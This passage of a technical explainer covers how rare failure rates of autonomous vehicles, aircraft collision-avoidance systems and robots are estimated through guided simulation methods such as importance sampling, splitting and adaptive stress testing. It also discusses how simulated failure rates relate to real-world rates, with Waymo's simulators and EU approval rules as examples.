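Waymo drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the second quarter of 2026. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive this distance without a single injury to show that it causes no more injuries than human drivers. This is the least demanding injury target in their table, and a version in service for only one week could just reach it. At Waymo's current rate, however, the fleet would have two or three injury crashes in that time. For deaths, one week provides about a seventieth of the required distance.

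Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, and acknowledges that dividing them into smaller groups would reduce the statistical power of the analysis. The combined figure fairly describes how the service has performed, but it is weaker evidence about the current version. Waymo relies on separate tests and reviews to decide whether a new release is ready.

Some evidence from earlier versions usually still counts after an update, since most updates leave most of the software unchanged. How much still counts depends on how likely the update is to have introduced a new danger. Suppose the old version had an acceptable failure probability, and engineers are 99% sure that the update adds no dangerous fault. A fault that causes frequent failures would soon appear in new tests, and one that causes very rare failures would add little risk, so the worst case is a fault of intermediate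 frequency. After about 3,700 runs of the new version without a failure, the possible fault adds less than one in a million to the average failure probability, whatever its frequency.

That is far below the three million clean runs needed without the earlier evidence, but the reduction comes entirely from the 99% figure. Engineers could try to support that figure with their record of past updates. By the 3/N rule, they would need about 300 updates in a row without a new dangerous fault, and they would have to be confident that they had noticed any that occurred. They would also have to assume that the next update resembles the previous ones, which is doubtful if it replaces a whole neural network.

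A developer who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can repeat the entire simulated test after each update, which is impossible with miles on the road. Each repeat requires the full number of runs. Warner and colleagues' truck simulator takes 47 seconds per run, so three million runs take about four and a half years on one machine.

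## How much can guided sampling save?

In the six-second car-following example, a well-chosen guided method needs about 6,300 runs to measure the failure probability to within 10%, whereas unguided sampling needs 100 million. Researchers who measured failure probabilities for simulated cars and rockets have reported smaller savings, often between twofold and a hundredfold, and some guided estimates were less accurate than unguided ones. The saving depends on how well the guidance matches the ways the system fails. If the guidance misses one of them, the estimate can be far too low and still look precise.

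### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation than in the assumed model, and corrects for this by giving each run a weight. Let P(x) be the likelihood of a sequence of disturbances x under the assumed model, and Q(x) its likelihood in the altered simulation. After N runs, the estimate of the failure probability is

(1/N) × Σ P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), over every run i that ends in failure.

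Each failing run is weighted by the ratio P/Q. A run that the altered simulation draws ten times as often as the original would counts as a tenth of a failure, so the estimate is right on average, as long as Q gives every possible failure some chance of occurring.

In the car example, suppose the tester raises the probability of a hard brake from 0.1 to 0.5. Six hard brakes in a row then occur in one run out of 64. Each hard brake is now five times as likely, so a colliding run has a weight of 0.2^6, or 0.000064. If 100 runs out of 6,400 end in a collision, the estimate is 100/6,400 × 0.000064, which is one in a million. Every collision has the same weight, so the estimate has the same relative error as the collision count, which is √(63/N) for N runs and falls to 10% at 6,300 runs.

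The table gives results for other braking probabilities and for the 12-second version of the example, which has a true failure probability of 6.4 in a million.

| Probability of a hard brake in the simulation | Runs for 10% relative error, six-second test | Runs for 10% relative error, 12-second test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (unguided) | 100 million | 16 million |
| 0.5 | 6,300 | 7,400 |
| 0.9 | 88 | 1.5 million |
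| 1 | 1 | No number is enough |

In the six-second test, making the leading car brake hard more often always improves the estimate. If it brakes hard every second, every run ends in a collision and has a weight of exactly one in a million, so a single run gives the right answer. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) explains that the best possible Q draws only failing runs, in proportion to their original likelihood, which makes every weight equal p. But nobody can construct this distribution for a real system without already knowing p.

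In the 12-second test, a poor guess at the braking probability can give a misleading estimate. Most of the test's collisions come after at least one quiet second. With a braking probability of 0.9, quiet seconds are rare, and each one multiplies a run's weight by nine. A few heavily weighted runs therefore determine the estimate, and most small tests contain too few of them. With a braking probability of 1, quiet seconds never occur. Every run collides in the sixth second, and the estimate is one in a million with no variation between runs, although the true figure is more than six times higher.

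### Learning which disturbances to favour

The cross-entropy method chooses Q by trial and error. The tester first decides on a family of distributions, such as all braking probabilities between zero and one, and a measure of how close each run came to failure. The method then repeats these steps:

1. It simulates a batch of runs from the current distribution.
2. It selects the most dangerous runs, for instance the worst 1% to 20%.
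3. It fits a new distribution from the family to the selected runs, using the weights P/Q so that likely runs count for more.
4. It stops when the selected runs are all failures, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the method starts with a braking probability of 0.1 in the six-second car example and selects the worst 4% of runs, plus any that tie with them. In a large first batch, these are the runs with at least two hard brakes in a row. The leader brakes hard in 39% of the seconds in those runs, so the braking probability is raised to 0.39. In the next batch, the selected runs are those with at least four hard brakes in a row, which raises the probability to 0.69. At that probability, about one run in nine ends in a collision, and fitting to the collisions gives a braking probability of 1.

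In the 12-second version, the method settles at a braking probability of about 0.69, because colliding runs include quiet seconds too. It would need about 12,000 runs for a relative error of 10%, compared with 7,400 at a probability of 0.5. The method selects the member of the family that most resembles the ideal distribution, which is not quite the same as the member with the smallest error.

O'Kelly and colleagues used the method on a much larger problem. They simulated six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of motorway in California. Driving software controlled one vehicle, and neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic controlled the other five. Nearly 500 random numbers described a run, including the starting positions and speeds, and 404 numbers inside the neural network that determined how the other drivers behaved. A run counted as dangerous if the shortest time to collision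 fell below a threshold.

In runs drawn from the learned distribution, other vehicles boxed in the vehicle under test, and those behind it drove about 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues report that these runs produced between two and 20 times as many dangerous events as unguided sampling, but this comparison leaves out the runs used to learn the distribution. For driving software that relied on laser sensors, the method used 100 rounds of 5,000 runs for learning, then another 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of a dangerous event. For the rarest events, at about one in 80,000 runs, roughly 160,000 unguided runs would have matched the standard error that the guided method reached with 600,000 runs, including those used for learning.

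Guided sampling did better on a second driving system, which also used camera images and took about 15 times as long to simulate. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the first system, so learning took only 20,000 runs and estimation another 50,000. Unguided sampling would have needed between 180,000 and 340,000 runs to reach the same standard error on the rarest events. For the most common events they tested, which occurred in about one in 2,000 runs, the guided estimate had a larger standard error than an unguided estimate from 50,000 runs.

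### Splitting

Splitting divides the path to failure into levels and copies the runs that reach each one, while keeping the disturbances at their assumed frequencies. In the car example, the levels can be gaps of five, four, three, two, one and zero units. The tester simulates one second from the full gap 5,400 times, and the leader brakes hard in about 540 of them. The tester then draws 5,400 copies at random from those 540, simulates each for another second with new random disturbances, and repeats this at every later level.

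Let pₖ be the probability of reaching the next level from level k. The failure probability is the product of these conditional probabilities, here 0.1^6, and the estimate is the product of the observed fractions. López and Azarbahram give an approximation for the square of its relative error with M segments per level:

Σ (1 − pₖ)/(pₖ M).

With six levels of probability 0.1, the sum is 54/M, so 5,400 segments per level give a relative error of 10%. The six levels together take 32,400 seconds of simulated time. Importance sampling with a braking probability of 0.5 takes at most 37,800 seconds, and unguided sampling takes 600 million seconds.

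The approximation ignores dependence between levels. This is harmless in the car example, because two cars with the same gap and the same time left are equally likely to fail. In a real system, runs that reach the same level can differ in ways that affect what happens next. If most of the copies descend from a few unusual runs, the true error is larger than the formula gives.

López and Azarbahram compared splitting with unguided sampling, giving each method five million simulated time steps. Their simulated wireless network failed if its delay rose above a limit and stayed there for five seconds. Unguided sampling could complete about 4,170 runs, so the smallest nonzero failure probability it could estimate was 2.4 in 10,000. Splitting with four levels could reach much rarer failures, and had a clear advantage below about one in 1,000. The splitting estimates were still rough. López and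 Azarbahram stopped each level once it had at least 20 successes and 100 attempts. By their formulas, if all four levels are difficult to reach, this gives a relative error of around 50% and an estimate about 20% too high on average.

Splitting only helps with failures that develop in stages. If a sensor fault with a probability of one in a million caused a collision immediately, no run would come partway to failure, so there would be no partly failed runs to copy.

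A related method, subset simulation, also multiplies conditional probabilities, but it simulates every run from the start instead of continuing copied runs from the middle. It makes small random changes to the disturbances of a run that reached a level, simulates the changed run, and keeps it only if it still reaches that level. Testers can therefore use it on software whose internal state is hidden, as long as they can set the disturbances directly.

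### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failing run instead of estimating p. The learning program receives a reward for each disturbance it chooses, which Lee and colleagues define as follows:

- At each time step, the program receives the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, log P(xₜ | sₜ).
- If the run ends in failure, it also receives a fixed bonus.
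- If the run ends safely, it loses points equal to the miss distance, which is how far the run was from failure.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying likelihoods, so among failing runs of this kind the most likely one has the highest total. The miss distance lets the program measure improvement before it has found any failure. In the aircraft study, a miss by 1,000 feet subtracts 1,000 points from the total, while the natural logarithm of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, the density of one failing path, is only about −40. The program therefore looks first for a near mid-air collision and then for a more likely one.

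For ACAS X, Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. The tree records the seeds tried so far, with one branch for each seed at each time step. Every iteration simulates one complete run. It starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c√(ln N / n),

where Q is the average total reward from that point onwards, N is the number of visits to the current point, n is the number of visits to the branch, and c is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has seldom tried. When the run leaves the known part of the tree, the program draws the remaining seeds at random, as in unguided sampling. It then updates the averages along the path.

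A rule also limits how quickly the search adds new branches. Without it, the search would try a new seed every time and never return to a promising one. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, 2,000 iterations allow about 320 different disturbances in the first second, with an average of six visits to each. The search can therefore examine the later seconds closely only along the few branches that look most dangerous.

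Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft encounters, searched each for 2,000 iterations, and found near mid-air collisions in 18. In a separate comparison, they gave tree search and unguided sampling the same computing time, up to roughly 40 minutes. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time increased, while unguided sampling found none.

The 18% find rate is the share of encounters in which the search found at least one failing path, so it doesn't measure how often the system fails. Many of those paths were extremely improbable, with combinations such as one aircraft turning unusually fast while the other descended unusually fast. The official probability of a near mid-air collision, for a later prototype on encounters from the same statistical model, was about 1.7 in 10,000, roughly a thousand times lower than the find rate. In the 82 encounters where the search found no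 failure, it may have missed one, or there may have been none to find.

It is also puzzling that unguided sampling found no failures. At the official rate, 200,000 unguided runs, as many as the 100 searches used, would contain about 35 near mid-air collisions. The timed comparison may have included fewer runs. The simulator, with its perfect sensors and obedient pilots, may also have been safer than the official ones, or few of the 100 starting situations may have been dangerous.

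The individual failures were more useful to engineers than the failure rate. In a test with three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of those encounters, each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three pilots got the same instruction about how fast to climb. The pilots followed it, and the aircraft came closer together without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this weakness and were working on it.

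Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one collision avoidance system failed and the other did not. They rewarded the program for a failure in one simulator and penalised it for a failure in the other. In 2,700 encounters, they found 28 failing paths for ACAS X alone and 39 for the older TCAS alone. They note that this agrees with earlier evidence in favour of ACAS X. However, the program returned up to ten paths per encounter, which were probably similar to one another. The 28 paths came from ten encounters and the 39 from 22, and chance alone would produce a difference that large between the encounter counts about one time in 20.

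### Comparisons at equal cost

*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods using the same number of simulator calls for each, between 50,000 and 100,000. One was a version of splitting that, like subset simulation, makes random changes to whole runs. Another was the paper's own method, neural bridge sampling, which moves a population of runs towards failure through a series of overlapping distributions and uses gradients to decide which changes to try. At each stage, a neural network also reshapes the space of disturbances so that the random changes can explore it more easily.

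Sinha and colleagues repeated each test ten times and compared the estimates with the results of millions of unguided runs. The errors they report show roughly how many unguided runs are needed to match one guided run.

| System under test | Failure probability | Unguided runs replaced by one run of splitting | Unguided runs replaced by one run of neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable test function | 3.6 in a million | 73 | 230 |
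| Car climbing a hill | 16 in a million | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Rocket landing, first design | 23 in a million | 34 | 110 |
| Rocket landing, second design | 240 in a million | 6 | 11 |
| Racing program A | 25 in a million | 1.1 | 5 |
| Racing program B | 9.5 in a million | 1.2 | 8 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten repeats, but the differences between systems are large. A low failure probability did not guarantee a large saving. Splitting did well on the rockets, where 100 random numbers described the wind gusts, but it did worse than unguided sampling on the hill-climbing car, where only two numbers varied. The car's failures lay in a thin, sharply curved region, and small random changes often led outside it. For racing program A, splitting had a slightly larger error than always estimating zero would have.

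The hill-climbing car also shows how guided sampling can complement a proof. Other researchers had formally verified its neural network controller for a range of starting positions with the car at rest. Sinha and colleagues added a very small random starting speed, which the proof did not cover, and the car then failed about 16 times in a million runs.

For the rockets, the saving was large enough to affect a design decision. The engineers wanted a failure probability below one in 100,000. Unguided sampling could show only that the second design missed this target, but neural bridge sampling showed that both designs missed it.

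Guided sampling has a fixed overhead because it uses its first runs to learn where the failures are. In the two-variable test, unguided sampling was more efficient when failures were more common than about one in 1,000. For rarer failures, Sinha and colleagues calculate that their method's advantage grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of failure, apart from a slowly changing factor. This holds if the distributions overlap enough at every stage.

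### Learned failure samplers

A cross-entropy search can only find a distribution in the chosen family, and simple families describe complicated failures poorly. In the study that included the two-sided pendulum, Delecki and colleagues replaced the simple family with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use. Their model learns to turn random noise into realistic sequences of disturbances by removing the noise in small steps.

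Delecki and colleagues first trained the model on ordinary disturbances. They then used it to generate sequences meant to bring the system closer to failure, simulated them, and measured how close each run came. In most of their tests, they set the next round's threshold so that the closest half of the runs met it, and retrained the model on all the sequences so far that met the previous threshold. They repeated this, usually with 10,000 runs per round, until the threshold reached failure.

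The largest test was of an automatic system that stops an F-16 fighter aircraft from hitting the ground. Each run used 1,200 random numbers, one for the error in each of six measurements at each of 200 time steps. Delecki and colleagues report that their method reproduced the range of real failures better than the cross-entropy method or adaptive stress testing, which tends to converge on a single failure mode.

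Checking the results required real failures from unguided sampling. For a simulated lunar lander that missed its landing pad about once in 1.8 million runs, collecting them took two billion runs and 520 days of computing. The diffusion model was limited to 100,000 runs, which the simulator could complete in less than 40 minutes at the same speed, not counting the time to train the model. The same number of unguided runs would probably have produced no failures. The F-16 system failed about once in 9,000 runs, so 100,000 unguided runs would have produced about 11 failures.

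The diffusion model generates examples of failures but does not directly give their probability. To estimate p from its samples, a tester would also need to calculate how likely the model was to generate each one. Delecki and colleagues mention this as a possibility.

### When guidance misses a failure mode

Arief and colleagues proved that importance sampling can give an estimate that is much too low while its measured error stays small. Their theorem concerns a single normally distributed disturbance that causes a failure if it is either too high or too low. For example, suppose an aircraft is pushed off the runway by any sideways gust more than four standard deviations to the right or more than three to the left. The probability of such a gust is about 0.00003 to the right and 0.00135 to the left.

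A tester who knows only about the right-hand failures centres the simulated gusts four standard deviations to the right. About half of the runs then fail. After 1,000 runs, the estimate is close to 0.00003, with a measured relative error of about 7%, but the true failure probability is 44 times higher. In theory the weights correct for the shift, but the altered simulation produces a left-hand failure only about once in 800 billion runs. The measured error is based only on the runs that occurred, so it doesn't reflect the missing left-hand failures. Unguided sampling would have revealed the problem quickly, because 10,000 runs contain about 14 failures, nearly all on the left.

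Arief and colleagues warn of the same risk in methods that learn their own guidance. The cross-entropy method can settle on one group of failures if its family of distributions can't represent several. Splitting can copy the descendants of one group until they crowd out the others. It can also discard runs that are heading for a failure if the chosen distance measure stays large until the last moment.

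The motorway results of O'Kelly and colleagues may be a sign that guided sampling missed some failures. The guided estimate was lower than the unguided one in seven of the eight published combinations of driving system and danger threshold. In the largest gap, the guided estimate was 19 dangerous events per 100,000 runs and the unguided one was 43, with standard errors of 3 and 9. Missed failures would produce this pattern, but chance could also explain it, because the thresholds overlap and the comparisons are therefore not independent.

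One precaution is to leave some runs unguided. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* draws a fraction α of its runs from a region where a learned model predicts failures, and the rest from the assumed distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), because even a failure outside the learned region occurs at least 1 − α times as often as in unguided sampling. The study uses this limit to derive an upper bound on p that holds with a stated confidence, even if the learned region is wrong.

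In one test, a small simulated drone had to climb quickly and then stay below a maximum height. It failed in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, the guided method gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from counting failures in unguided runs. The learned region missed some failures, but the unguided share of the runs still covered them. The improvement matters little because a failure that occurs about once in 73 runs is easy to measure without guidance.

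For rare failures, the same formula shows how much this protection costs. The upper bound includes the term

7 ln(2/β) W / (3(N − 1)),

where 1 − β is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, this term is at least 8.6/N, even if the guidance is perfect. Certifying a failure probability below one in a million would therefore take at least 8.6 million runs, while unguided sampling can do it with three million runs if none of them fails. A sharper formula might reduce the 8.6. However, if a failure mode could be anywhere, only the unguided share of the runs can be relied on to find it, and the number of runs it takes is still proportional to 1/p.

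Large savings therefore require an assumption about where the failures are. Arief and colleagues explicitly assume, roughly, that if one combination of disturbances causes a failure, increasing any of those disturbances will also cause one. Under this assumption, their method learns a region that is certain to contain every failure. The assumption is plausible for the number of hard brakes in the car example, but it is false for the runway, where a gust in either direction can cause a failure, unless the tester treats the two directions separately.

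### Too many variables

Guidance can also fail when it changes disturbances unrelated to the failure. Suppose the six-second car simulator also includes 20 braking decisions by drivers on another road, each with a probability of 0.1. These decisions do not affect the gap, so unguided sampling still needs 100 million runs. If importance sampling raises every braking probability to 0.5, including the other drivers', each irrelevant decision multiplies the required number of runs by about 1.64. The 20 decisions together raise the total from 6,300 to about 127 million, more than unguided sampling needs.

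The estimate is still correct on average, but the weights now vary enormously for reasons unrelated to the collision. A tester who knows which drivers matter can reduce this variation by sampling the other drivers' behavior as usual. In a simulator with hundreds of random numbers, the tester also has to find out which ones matter.

O'Kelly and colleagues dealt with this by limiting how far the method could move from the assumed model. It could shift the average of each of the 404 numbers describing the other drivers' behaviour by at most 0.01. This kept the weights manageable and the drivers reasonably human, but it also limited how often dangerous events could occur, which may be one reason the savings were modest. They left methods that cope better with many variables to future work.

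### Use in the car industry

Industry already uses some of these methods. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues asked 21 practitioners at a large car company to assess 17 research papers on testing automated driving. One of the papers used subset simulation to estimate how likely driving software is to fail in realistic traffic. The practitioners said that they already used similar techniques, and that a key limitation was the large number of variables in a traffic scenario.

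The practitioners were more sceptical about programs that learn to cause failures. In two of the papers, reinforcement learning changed the surroundings until the driving software broke a requirement, and they doubted that the resulting situations were realistic. They preferred methods that learned from recorded traffic or restricted the search to plausible behaviour. Adaptive stress testing, for example, includes a likelihood term in the reward, but very unlikely failures still appeared in the results of the aircraft study.

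The company also faced practical obstacles. Many of its test scenarios were recordings of real drives that its software could not yet freely alter, which rules out any method that has to choose the disturbances. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods, because their relative strengths were hard to judge from separate papers. Song and colleagues held workshops at a single company to collect engineers' opinions about which methods would be useful. They did not test the methods, so the study does not show how many runs the methods would save.

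## When does a simulated failure rate hold in the real world?

A simulated failure rate can be wrong because of sampling error or model error. Sampling error is the chance variation in the number of failures, and it shrinks as the tester adds runs. Model error is the difference between the simulator and reality. Adding runs doesn't reduce it, and when failures are rare, a small model error can make the estimated rate several times too high or too low.

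### Small mistakes in the car-following example

In the six-second example, the leading car brakes hard with probability 0.1 each second, and a collision needs six hard brakes in a row. If real drivers brake hard with probability 0.12, the true failure probability is 0.12^6, or 3.0 in a million, three times the simulated figure. A tester who runs the original simulator ten billion times will still estimate one in a million, with a relative error of 1%.

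Mistakes about how one disturbance affects the next can matter far more. The table shows the true collision rate for several kinds of driver. The tester simulates all of them as having a 10% chance of braking in each second, regardless of whether they braked in earlier seconds.

| How the leading driver really brakes | Collisions per million six-second runs |
|---|---|
| Hard in 8% of seconds, independently | 0.26 |
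| Hard in 10% of seconds, independently (as simulated) | 1 |
| Hard in 12% of seconds, independently | 3.0 |
| Hard in 10% of seconds, but one hard brake follows another with probability 0.2 | 32 |
| Hard in 10% of seconds, but one hard brake follows another with probability 0.5 | 3,125 |

In the last three rows, an ordinary minute of driving is much the same, but the collision rates differ by a factor of 1,000. The landing aircraft from the section on waiting times is similarly sensitive to gust strength. If the gusts were 10% stronger than assumed, it would land more than one unit from the centre line about 11 times as often.

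A tester may need far more data to check that the brakes are independent than to estimate the braking probability. If they are independent, nine hours of recorded driving are enough to estimate p to within about 10%. A repeat probability of 0.5 would soon show up in the recordings, but drivers might behave normally after one or two hard brakes and differently after five, for example in a pile-up. Five in a row occur about once in 100,000 seconds if the brakes are independent, so measuring the chance of a sixth to within 10% would take about 900 such sequences, or 25,000 hours of driving.

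Estimates of rare failures therefore depend most on extreme disturbances and the links between them, for which data are scarcest. A tester can at least check how much this uncertainty matters by repeating the calculation with other plausible disturbance models. This may not require new runs, because importance sampling weights can also adjust existing runs for a different model. In the car example, if a small set of recordings were consistent with any braking probability from 0.08 to 0.12, the tester would have to report a range of failure rates from 0.26 to 3.0 in a million.

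### Where aircraft encounter models come from

In the ACAS X tests, Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions of two aircraft and the pilots' own steering from the radar-based Lincoln Laboratory model. Once a pilot began to respond to an ACAS X instruction, a fixed rule determined the aircraft's climb or descent, but its turns and changes of speed still came from the model.

For three aircraft, the team used a simpler arrangement called the star model. It places the aircraft at equal angles on a circle, all heading for the centre, and draws their speeds and altitudes evenly from a chosen range. Some two-aircraft failures involved unusually fast turns, but no three-aircraft failures did. Lee and colleagues attribute this difference to the star model.

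Even a model based on good data omits things. The ACAS X simulator had no traffic alerts, which probably made its encounters too dangerous, because real pilots who have been alerted are less likely to manoeuvre suddenly towards the other aircraft. Its obedient pilots and noiseless sensors made the encounters too safe, and Lee and colleagues list sensor noise among the reasons why near mid-air collisions can't be eliminated. These errors may partly cancel, but nobody can tell by how much without measuring each one.

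A comparison between two systems can be more reliable than either system's failure rate. Across the three official sets of encounters, the failure probability of ACAS X varied more than a hundredfold, but its improvement over the older TCAS ranged only from 17% to 54%.

### Where driving models come from

The simplest driving simulators replay recorded traffic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares this to stepping into a video, because the surrounding traffic moves but does not react to the vehicle under test. If that vehicle brakes earlier than the recorded one did, a replayed car behind may hit it, even though a real driver would have slowed down.

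In a closed-loop simulator, other road users react. Their behaviour may come from rules or from neural networks trained on recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues used such networks to control the five other vehicles in their motorway tests. These networks learn from many examples of ordinary driving but very few of the last second before a crash, so they can reproduce everyday traffic accurately and still mispredict whether a driver will brake or swerve in an emergency.

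### Realism or more runs?

A more realistic simulator usually takes longer per run, so a tester with a fixed amount of computing time gets fewer runs. Suppose the tester has one day on one machine and a choice of two simulators. The simple one takes 0.01 seconds per run but gives a failure probability three times too high. The detailed one gives exactly the right probability but takes 47 seconds per run, as long as the truck simulator of Warner and colleagues.

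If the true failure probability is one in a million, the simple simulator produces about 26 failures in 8.6 million runs, for an estimate of three in a million. The detailed simulator completes about 1,840 runs, almost certainly without a failure, which shows only that the probability is below about one in 610. The simple simulator is therefore more useful in this case, even though it is less realistic. If the true probability is one in 100, however, the detailed simulator produces about 18 failures and an estimate with a relative error of 23%, while the simple simulator's estimate is still wrong by a factor of three.

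In practice, the tester doesn't know how wrong the simple simulator is, but can find out by running some of the same situations in both simulators, or in a simulator and the real world.

### Pairing simulated and real drives

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used such pairs to estimate a real-world average from fewer real tests. They took 138 recorded drives through intersections, measured how close the car came to another vehicle in each one, and reconstructed the same drives in a simulator. They also ran 781 additional simulated drives. Their estimate is

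real average + β × (average of the additional simulated drives − average of the paired simulated drives).

The number β depends mainly on how closely the simulated and real results vary together. If the 138 paired drives came unusually close to other vehicles in simulation, they probably did in reality too, and the formula raises the real average to compensate. A constant error in the simulator does not affect the estimate. If the simulator overstates every distance by two metres, both simulated averages rise by two metres and the difference between them stays the same.

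With n real drives, k additional simulated ones and the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is the ordinary variance multiplied by

1 − ρ² × k/(k + n),

where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. It is 1 if the simulated results predict the real ones perfectly, apart from a constant shift or scale, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. For the distance at intersections, the correlation was 0.995 and the variance fell by 82.9%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives instead of 138.

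The method barely helped for a four-legged robot following commands to move at a given speed. The robot's tracking errors in 200 real tests had a correlation of only 0.07 with the simulated errors, and adding the simulations lowered the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the tests to train a program that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to about 0.62, but the variance was still only about 6% lower than with the real tests alone.

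Luo and colleagues stress that their method estimates averages and doesn't address rare extremes. Judging by the formula, it would help little with rare failures. Suppose a simulator reproduces half of all real failures, and half of its simulated failures also happen in reality. The correlation is then about 0.5, and even unlimited simulation would save only a quarter of the real drives. A correlation of 0.995 could save about 99% of them, but measuring a failure probability of one in a million to within 10% would still take about a million real drives.

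### Betting on the next real trial

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, don't require any one simulator to be accurate. They start with a collection of simulators, each of which predicts the average real result and how much it varies. The method then repeats these steps:

1. It combines the predictions, giving more weight to simulators that have predicted well so far.
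2. It places an imaginary bet on whether the next real result will be above or below the current estimate. The bet is larger when the combined prediction is far from the estimate and the expected variation is small.
3. The testers carry out the real trial, and the method adds the gain or subtracts the loss from an imaginary fortune.
4. It updates the estimate, which is an average of the real results so far, weighted by the size of each bet.

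The fortune shows whether the simulators help predict the results. If they don't, the chance that the fortune ends the test at 20 or more times its starting value is at most 5%. Growth on that scale is therefore good evidence that they help, though it doesn't give the probability that the estimate is better than an ordinary average.

Mahboob and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that moved a small bucket to a target 102 millimetres away. They ran 119 real trials, treated the average error as the true value, and applied the method to 90 overlapping sequences of 30 trials. The "simulators" were collections of invented probability distributions that contained no model of the arm. Most collections gave a more accurate estimate than the ordinary average, especially in the later rounds. A collection deliberately skewed towards low values did not help.

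In a second test, a simulated humanoid robot stood in for the real one, and ten other simulations with different physical settings supplied the predictions. These simulations predicted poorly at first but did better than the invented distributions in later rounds. An idealised version of the method gave the best results overall, but it requires knowing the true average in advance. Mahboob and colleagues have not yet proved how closely the practical version approaches it.

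The method is intended for results that vary from trial to trial, such as a positioning error. For rare failures, it has the same problem as unguided sampling. Its estimate is a weighted average of real results, so if 30 real trials contain no failure, the estimated failure probability is zero, whatever the simulators predicted.

### Using simulation to choose real tests

Testers looking for real failures can use simulation to choose which situations to try. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) pair a "target" system with a "proxy", usually a simulator, because the target takes more resources to test. After each batch of target tests, a program learns where the proxy was wrong and corrects its predictions. It then selects situations that seem likely to cause failures and differ from those already tested.

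Parashar and colleagues report that their method found up to twice as many failures as random selection or other guided methods. On a real four-legged robot, about 60% of the situations it chose led to a failure, compared with 50% for another method. About 20% led to a severe failure, while the other method found no severe failures. These results come from two repeats of 30 tests each, so the difference of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

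The benefit of adding proxy data depended on how well the proxy predicted failures. In a test of driving software's vision, the target data were real camera images and the proxy data were synthetic copies of the same scenes. The correlation between the two was about 0.5, and with the proxy data added, the learned program could recognise 49% of failures, up from 18%. In a test of route-planning software, the proxy replayed recorded traffic and the target was a simulator with reactive traffic. The correlation was only about 0.15 where failures occurred, and the proxy added little.

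Luo and colleagues had found a higher correlation, about 0.43, for a similar measure across all the intersection scenes in the same dataset. A simulator may therefore match its target less well on dangerous drives than on ordinary ones, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Simulator speed also limited these tests. The robot-grasping simulator took about 83 seconds per evaluation, so the team had time for only 110 evaluations. The simulator for the four-legged robot took two seconds per evaluation, which allowed 2,000.

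### Waymo's simulators

Waymo uses simulation to train, test and validate its driving software. According to Waymo, an AI "critic" looks for undesirable driving in the millions of miles its cars cover on the road each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a generative model that simulates scenes as camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's engineers can set the car's route, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, or describe a scene in words. Examples include a tornado, a flooded street, an elephant and a truck blocking the road while facing the wrong way. Waymo's own recordings might contain few or no such events.

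Engineers can also start with a recorded drive and ask what would have happened if the car had behaved differently. They can compare the generated images with the recording while the simulated car follows the original route, but once it leaves that route, the recording no longer shows what the other drivers would have done.

Waymo describes the model's output as "hyper-realistic" and says a more efficient version simulates long scenes with much less computation while remaining highly realistic. The announcement supports these claims with example videos, but gives no figures for how closely the generated sensor data match real data or how closely simulated crash rates match those on the road. A simulated encounter with an elephant can reveal a fault in the driving software, but how much that fault contributes to the real failure rate depends on how often cars meet elephants. The announcement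 doesn't explain how Waymo would estimate the frequency of such rare events.

Waymo has enough road data to partly check its simulator. Its driverless cars have had about 180 injury crashes, so the company could simulate the same streets and software versions and compare the predicted rate with the actual one. Agreement would support the simulator's estimates of injury crashes but would be much weaker evidence for its estimates of deaths, since the record contains only about three crashes with a serious injury or a death.

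Waymo (2026) has also introduced ReD, short for Reference Driver, a model of how a careful and competent human would respond to a dangerous situation. Waymo developed it with researchers at TU Delft, a Dutch university, and they published the research in *Nature Communications*. ReD updates its estimates of what other road users intend, then chooses whether to brake, swerve or do both. Waymo compares how well its own software avoids collisions with how well ReD does.

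If ReD and Waymo's software face the same simulated situations, some simulator errors will affect both and partly cancel, as in the comparison between ACAS X and TCAS. But ReD is also a model, so an error in its reaction times or choice of manoeuvre would distort the comparison. According to Waymo, ReD can also model how a competent driver anticipates risks and stays out of conflicts, so the comparison need not be limited to last-second reactions. The comparison still covers only the situations that Waymo simulates, and the crash rate also depends on how often each occurs on the road.

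### What regulators require

The European Union has rules on the use of simulation to approve automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the set of simulation programs a manufacturer uses to validate its system, and specifies what the manufacturer must document. One of its stated purposes is to provide criteria for assessing validation results from such toolchains. The regulation remains in force, and an amendment on automated valet parking took effect on 24 March 2026, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking*.

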